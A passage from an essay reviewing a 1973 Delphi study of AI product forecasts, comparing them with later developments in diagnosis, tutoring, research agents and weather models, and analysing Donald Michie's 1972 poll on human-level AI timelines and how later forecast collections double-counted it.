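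The first machines that regulators allowed to diagnose without a doctor did not converse with patients. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In a trial at primary-care clinics, it detected the disease in 87% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. It made autonomous diagnoses in ordinary commercial use, but only of one disease from one kind of picture.

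Language models made diagnostic systems conversational. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary-care doctors in 159 scenarios, in which actors playing patients described their complaints by text message. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. A second version, also from 2025, could ask for and interpret skin photographs, electrocardiograms and laboratory reports, which brings it close to the 1974 wording. The text format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely work by text message and could not examine anybody.

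Most evidence from real clinics concerns machines that advise a clinician. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health reported that, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. But access to a model made almost no difference when Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. The half randomly given GPT-4 scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. The model alone scored much higher than either group, so the doctors evidently did not make good use of it.

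The authors expected such machines to improve care for people far from medical centres and to change what doctors need to learn. The retina camera and the Nairobi clinics support the first expectation. The authors also mentioned longer lives and population pressure as possible results, but the machines came too late to contribute much to the rise in life expectancy since 1974.

### The robot tutor

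The tutor was to offer complex interaction "near the level provided by a human teacher". In 1974 the best systems allowed what researchers called mixed initiative, in which the student could interrupt the lesson with an unexpected question. The classic example is SCHOLAR, a program by Jaime Carbonell that taught the geography of South America. Researchers were planning systems that would question students to find out what they understood and then choose a teaching strategy to correct their misunderstandings.

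By the mid-1980s researchers had built computer tutors for a few subjects. John Anderson's group at Carnegie-Mellon wrote one for the programming language LISP that compared each step a student took with a model of how good and poor students solve the problem. In an early trial, students took about 15 hours to finish the lessons with the program, 11 hours with a human tutor and 26 hours on their own, and all three groups did equally well on the tests. Judged by how much students learned, the forecast was nearly right in this one subject.

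VanLehn's 2011 review suggests that this was not a fluke. It put the average gain from human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations and the gain from programs that check each step at 0.76. An effect of that size moves an average student to about the 78th percentile. Gains in ordinary schools were smaller. When RAND tested a commercial descendant of Anderson's tutors in 147 American schools, it found no gain in the first year and a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations among high-school students in the second.

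The programs could not hold a conversation, and they took a lot of work to extend because somebody had to work out the steps and mistakes for every type of problem in advance. AutoTutor, developed at the University of Memphis from the late 1990s, conversed with students about physics and computing. A later version monitored their faces and posture for signs of boredom and confusion, which was the closest anyone had come to the forecast's "bio-sensed responses".

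A language model can discuss almost any school subject without such preparation. Its effect on learning depends on how it responds when a student asks for the answer. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a plain version of GPT-4, a version that gave hints written by teachers, or neither. Students with the plain version solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse when they later took an exam without it. The hints largely removed this harm but did not raise exam scores above the control group's.

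Other trials have found substantial gains. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. The students learned more with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and in less time. The tests were short and covered two lessons, and the students were motivated. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, according to a 2025 World Bank study.

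Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi made the most direct comparison with human tutors in a British trial, also in 2025. Human tutors checked messages drafted by the model LearnLM and approved 76% of them with little or no editing. Students who chatted with the supervised model solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by human tutors alone. By then other models could also speak and listen. Computer tutors therefore largely met the description in about 2025, except that most commercial ones ignore bodily responses.

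### The automated intelligence system

IEEE Spectrum called this product "a general augmenter of human intelligence". Systems of the time could sort data into clusters or search a database for a chain of inferences linking two facts, but a person had to select the relevant information and enter it in the right form. The forecast machine would not need a person to do this.

In the mid-1970s researchers from Stanford and a defence contractor built a narrow military version called HASP, which inferred which ships were in an area from a continuous stream of underwater microphone reports. It combined the sounds with shipping schedules and intelligence reports and revised its conclusions as new data arrived. From the early 1990s banks used neural networks to check card payments for fraud. Both kinds of system could reach only the kinds of conclusion their designers had chosen beforehand.

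In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that the more ambitious part, the search for insights, was possible in principle. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and another reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of circulation, had unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both groups, and Swanson combined their findings to propose fish oil as a treatment. He did most of the reading himself, because programs could find words in an article but not understand its claims.

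Research agents can now do this reading. In February 2025 OpenAI began selling Deep Research, which searches the web for several minutes, follows up what it finds and writes a report. That September it added a feature that researches subjects of interest to the user overnight, without a new request each time. Kosmos, a system for scientists that appeared in November 2025, could read about 1,500 papers and write its own data analyses in a single run. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements from data analyses and 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Kosmos met the description, but it was weakest at producing the insights the authors had wanted from such a machine.

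They also foresaw that governments might use it to monitor citizens' actions. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 and 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a platform that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flagged people for investigation. Its grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and leaving home by the back door. The platform applied crude rules and did not need the kind of reasoning the forecast machine was supposed to have.

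### The inquiry and weather systems

Workshop participants expected two related products by the end of the 1980s, an automated inquiry system and an "insightful" weather analysis system. IEEE Spectrum describes neither in detail, so the products' names are the only basis for judging these forecasts.

On that basis, the inquiry system arrived on time. Bill Woods had already built a program that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks, and it correctly handled 78% of 111 requests at a conference in 1971. By the early 1980s companies could buy Intellect, which turned English questions into database searches. A machine that could answer questions on nearly any subject arrived only with ChatGPT in 2022.

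Weather forecasts improved steadily after 1974, but for most of that time AI contributed little. The gains came from better physical equations, faster computers and satellites. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physical one. Such models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating from physical equations. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step called "intelligent advisors", in which one model interprets radar and satellite pictures, another drafts the bulletin and a third looks up procedures and past events. These advisors fit the word "insightful" better than anything earlier, but the paper describes them as still under development, more than 35 years after the date the workshop forecast.

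### The problems the authors had listed as unsolved

Firschein and his colleagues ended their magazine article with a list of fundamental problems that explain most of the delays. The first was that a computer could not find a useful representation of a problem for itself, although a programmer could give it one. Game programs depended on representations that people had "painfully derived". Neural networks changed this by adjusting their own internal representations during training. The system of Lehrach and colleagues reads the rules of an unfamiliar game and works out how to store the position, which Firschein and his colleagues said no general program could do.

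Programs had a related difficulty with perception. People often recognise a part of something from their impression of the whole, but programs had to start with the parts, which had too many possible interpretations for them to handle. In 2012, neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures overtook hand-designed vision programs. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, lets a network interpret each part of its input in light of all the others.

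In the paper's example about a car and a toy in the driveway, "it" refers to three different things. The "it" that was somebody's fault is the accident, the "it" that should not have been there is probably the toy, and the "it" that was "nicked and had to be repaved" must be the driveway, because toys aren't paved. A program needs everyday knowledge to work this out, and one response was to write that knowledge down. From 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project employed people to enter millions of everyday facts and rules by hand, but it never produced a program that understood ordinary text reliably.

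Hector Levesque later turned such sentences into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, choosing examples in which grammar gives no clue. At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% without special training, and within a year another model, trained on many similar examples, reached 90%, close to human scores. These models had learned the knowledge by predicting missing or next words in enormous amounts of text. The method developed from the word counts that Jelinek's group used for dictation, but it needed text from the web and far more computing power than anyone had in 1974.

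The last item was logical deduction. Programs slowed down as facts were added, and they could not treat a whale as a mammal for one purpose and a fish for another. Language models handle such inconsistency easily, but they may also contradict themselves. For strict proofs, researchers have combined a model that suggests promising steps with a program that checks them. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, one of them built this way, together solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

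The authors observed that programs designed for great generality usually performed very badly, and that remained true for more than forty years. Because every product in this group needed generality, many narrow versions appeared early but did not meet the full descriptions.

### Effects on people and institutions

The authors thought machines might supply conversation, companionship and "even physical gratification", and that people might have less contact with one another as a result. They said they were unsure what would follow. Machine companionship is now common. In a 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

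It is less clear whether this reduces human contact. Americans spent about 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, according to the US Surgeon General. The pandemic explains part of that fall, but the decline had begun earlier, before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers had not assigned people to heavy use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

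IEEE Spectrum also suggested that machines might have a profound psychological effect as they took over activities that had seemed uniquely human. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most chess players kept playing after computers surpassed them two decades earlier.

Weather prediction now depends almost completely on machines, since nobody can produce a useful five-day forecast by hand. Human forecasters still interpret the results, and Jean and colleagues expect experts to keep checking warnings on which lives depend. Economic forecasters still routinely overrule their models. There is some evidence that dependence weakens skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they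 found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, and other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

The forecast that fewer people would make the decisions has had mixed results. Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that software which gives people better information tends to shift decisions down to plant managers and workers, while cheaper communication shifts them up to headquarters. AI can also concentrate decisions outside the organization, with the supplier. Hundreds of American hospitals used a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the medical-records company Epic, so one company's choices about what counted as a warning sign affected patients in all of them. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the system at one university hospital and found that it missed two-thirds of the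 patients who developed sepsis.

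## The human-level AI table and its use in later collections of forecasts

Later writers have used a table on page 116 of the conference paper more than any of the product forecasts. The table gives computer scientists' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, a question that was not part of the Delphi study. The estimates appear to come from a separate poll taken in 1972, and that poll is counted twice in one widely used collection of forecasts.

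### The 1972 poll

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, published the poll in *Nature* six months before the conference. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he described the respondents only as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He did not explain how he found them or how many others declined to answer.

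The main question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Respondents seem to have had five possible answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. They also estimated when AI research would produce significant industrial spin-off, and when AI research and brain science would begin to contribute to each other.

Most respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie described a slower danger, in which city dwellers come to depend for electricity, banking and policing on automatic networks that nobody fully understands. He suggested auditing computer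 programs as one precaution.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll, but archives suggest that he did. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found the same survey among the papers of a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence that Michie organised at Lake Como in June 1972. He gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last. Most were his friends or fellow members of a small group of leading AI researchers. If he recruited the poll's 67 respondents in the same way, they were well informed but unrepresentative of the field.

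Michie presented the results only as samples of opinion because, he wrote, an objective basis for predicting progress was "lacking at present".

### The median answer

The usual reading of the table comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives these shares, which add up to 101% because of rounding:

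| Years until human-level AI | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 1992–2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 | After 2022 | 42% |

The first group contains 27% of the respondents and the first two together contain 59%, so the median respondent is in the second group and chose the 50-year option. Later writers therefore give the median as 2022.

This date is imprecise. Grace (2015) of AI Impacts pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that people who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the middle group's expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the true median was about 42 years, or 2014.

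The last option is even coarser, since it covers any time more than 50 years away. It may also include people who thought human-level AI would never come, because the poll had no "never" option. A 2006 poll did have one. It was taken at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. When asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of participants chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

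The 1972 respondents do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. Someone who thought human-level AI was equally likely to take 15 years or 100 had no good answer to choose. Later surveys address this by having respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also reports the poll, using the graph in Michie's article, and gives the shares for the five answers as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Converted to percentages and grouped as in the table above, they come to 29%, 31% and 40%. Muehlhauser's figures, which come from the table in the conference paper, are close to these, so the graph and the table very likely show the same poll. The total of 62 also suggests that about five of the 67 respondents skipped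 this question, though Grace counts 63 answers.

### One poll counted twice

The double counting began with a database of AI predictions that researchers compiled around 2012 for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Stuart Armstrong described 257 predictions, 95 of which he could interpret as dates for human-level AI. He reduced each survey to its median answer, so the Michie poll carried no more weight than a single journalist's guess.

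The MIRI dataset also contained a survey attributed to "Firschein and Coles". Grace concluded in 2015 that this was an accidental duplicate of the Michie poll, which Firschein and his co-authors mention in their paper. Without the duplicate, the dataset has only eleven predictions from before 1980 besides the Michie poll. Muehlhauser found that the compilers did much of their work without access to the original sources, and that secondary accounts of old forecasts were often wrong. Someone who knew only that the 1973 paper was a survey of AI experts could easily have mistaken the human-level AI table for its main result.

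One extra entry made little difference to a collection of 95, but reducing the Michie poll to its median mattered more because it hid the long forecasts. Armstrong reported that nobody before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years for human-level AI, yet about two-fifths of the people in the poll had done so. He thought long forecasts were missing because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible rather than give a date. That may be true of published statements, but by 1972 many specialists evidently expected it to take more than fifty years.

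AI Impacts handles the overlap more carefully, showing Michie's graph and the table together as apparently the same data on its page about the poll (January 2015, last updated December 2020). It still credits the table to "Firschein and Coles", leaving out two of the four authors.

Neither AI Impacts' page nor Grace's essay gives any of the Delphi study's product dates, and Muehlhauser also uses the paper only for its table. AI Impacts, Grace and Muehlhauser were looking for forecasts of human-level AI, and Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on that subject until 2005. But anyone who knows the 1973 paper only through these collections will miss the forecasts that Firschein and colleagues gathered themselves, which are much easier to check.

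### Were early experts absurdly optimistic?

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them deserved. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that, in 1978, machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by designing better machines. By 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

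One of the most quoted examples is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's robot, could explore the moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

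Grace used the Michie poll to argue that the optimists were not typical. Its median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually thirty to forty. As of January 2015, nearly three-quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The poll's 63 respondents also far outnumbered the other eleven early predictions in the MIRI dataset, so she reasoned that if the two differed, the eleven were the outliers.

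That last step depends on who the 63 respondents were. A large sample does not help if Michie chose them in a way that favoured one opinion, and people working "close to" a field may be more cautious about it than those inside. But published predictions have a worse problem, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so publicly. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Remarks like this are less memorable than a promise of thinking machines by 1978. The poll is therefore better evidence of typical specialist opinion in 1972 than the famous quotations are.

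More than a quarter of the poll's respondents, however, were far too optimistic and expected human-level AI by 1992. The poll also came sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when the field was already under attack. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, and the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report to Britain's Science Research Council that was especially critical of Michie's research. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the first years, but argues that they soon became more realistic.

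The answer options may also have influenced the result. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible to them and anything later seems overconfident. Three of the five options in the Michie poll were in that range, yet the most popular answer was "more than 50".

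The strongest evidence against Grace's view is the Delphi forecast in the paper that reprinted the table. The Delphi panel came from the same field at about the same time, and its product dates were mostly decades too early. The two results are compatible if, as those dates suggest, the experts thought useful machines would not need human-level intelligence. Michie seems to have held a similar view. He thought that primitive but complete "working models" of intelligence, which could plan, perceive, recover from errors and learn from experience, were "not very far off", but he treated the time needed to reach near-human performance as a separate question. If his colleagues agreed, their main mistake was to overestimate how much a machine could do without near-human intelligence.

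### After 2022

Grace's remark about unrefuted answers soon became outdated. The median date passed at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, and few people thought ChatGPT had the intelligence of an adult. The 32% who chose fifty years were therefore wrong, in addition to the 27% who were already wrong. Only the arrival of human-level AI before 2022 could have refuted the remaining answer, "more than 50 years".

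How far off the fifty-year group was depends on what "adult human level" means. By late 2026 the leading AI models were better than most adults at mathematics, programming and written examinations. If intellectual work of this kind is the standard, the fifty-year answers were only a few years too early. Müller and Bostrom used a broader standard in their survey, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many professions involve physical work that robots still cannot do, so by that standard the most cautious respondents have been right so far. It is unclear from Michie's question which standard the respondents had in mind.

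Four decades later, experts still gave the fifty-year forecast some chance of being right. Müller and Bostrom questioned 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including some of the most cited researchers in AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human-level machine by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 24 years away, about half as long as the median respondent expected in 1972.

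In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question was about methods rather than dates, so the answers can't be placed on Michie's graph. At the time, the heads of several AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a few years. As in 1972, the specialists surveyed sounded more cautious than the people whose predictions made the news. This supports Grace's warning about judging a whole field by its public statements, though it does not show which group was right.

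Opinions about a takeover are harder to compare, because Michie's respondents chose words to describe the risk, while respondents to later surveys gave numbers. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. Michie's respondents in 1972 might have disagreed about whether to call that chance negligible or substantial.

### How contemporaries received the Delphi study

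Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computing at the University of California, Irvine, cited the Delphi study within two months. In *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* he described its subject as "plausible AI applications and their possible impacts". Several other works he cited were about politics and power, including his own memo on how urban data systems shift power. The Delphi study's questions covered likelihood and desirability, but not who would gain from each social effect or who would decide.

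Michie admired the Delphi paper. Some time between 1973 and 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh course on the philosophy, social implications and practice of machine intelligence, and Powell found that the paper was the only preliminary reading he recommended. Powell is more critical of the paper, which she connects with a habit among leading AI researchers of treating social questions as matters for forecasting. After the Lake Como meeting, the director of the villa complained that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. The Delphi study also relied on AI experts and could have used people from those fields too.

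The paper seems to have had little influence on later research. In May 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library listed one citation of it, though such counts miss many older works.

By 1983 most of the published prototype dates had arrived or were very close. That August Margaret Boden, who studied AI and the mind at the University of Sussex, contributed an essay to a meeting near Vienna, collected in Trappl and Vasko (1983), *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. She did not mention the Delphi study but discussed several of the same machines. The robot tutor was already due, but Boden thought that a program closely adapted to each student's strengths and weaknesses was a long-range goal, because it would need a detailed model of what the student knew. She expected expert systems to multiply over the next ten years but considered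 the existing ones inflexible and limited to very narrow subjects.

She was harsher about predictions that people would buy machines as substitutes for human company, an idea that Firschein and his colleagues had also raised. She thought these predictions grossly underestimated the technical difficulty, but she took seriously the worry that people might have less contact with one another. She blamed journalists for much of the sensationalism about AI, but also some researchers, such as a senior computer scientist at MIT who had cheerfully told BBC viewers that superintelligent machines would find people too boring to talk to.
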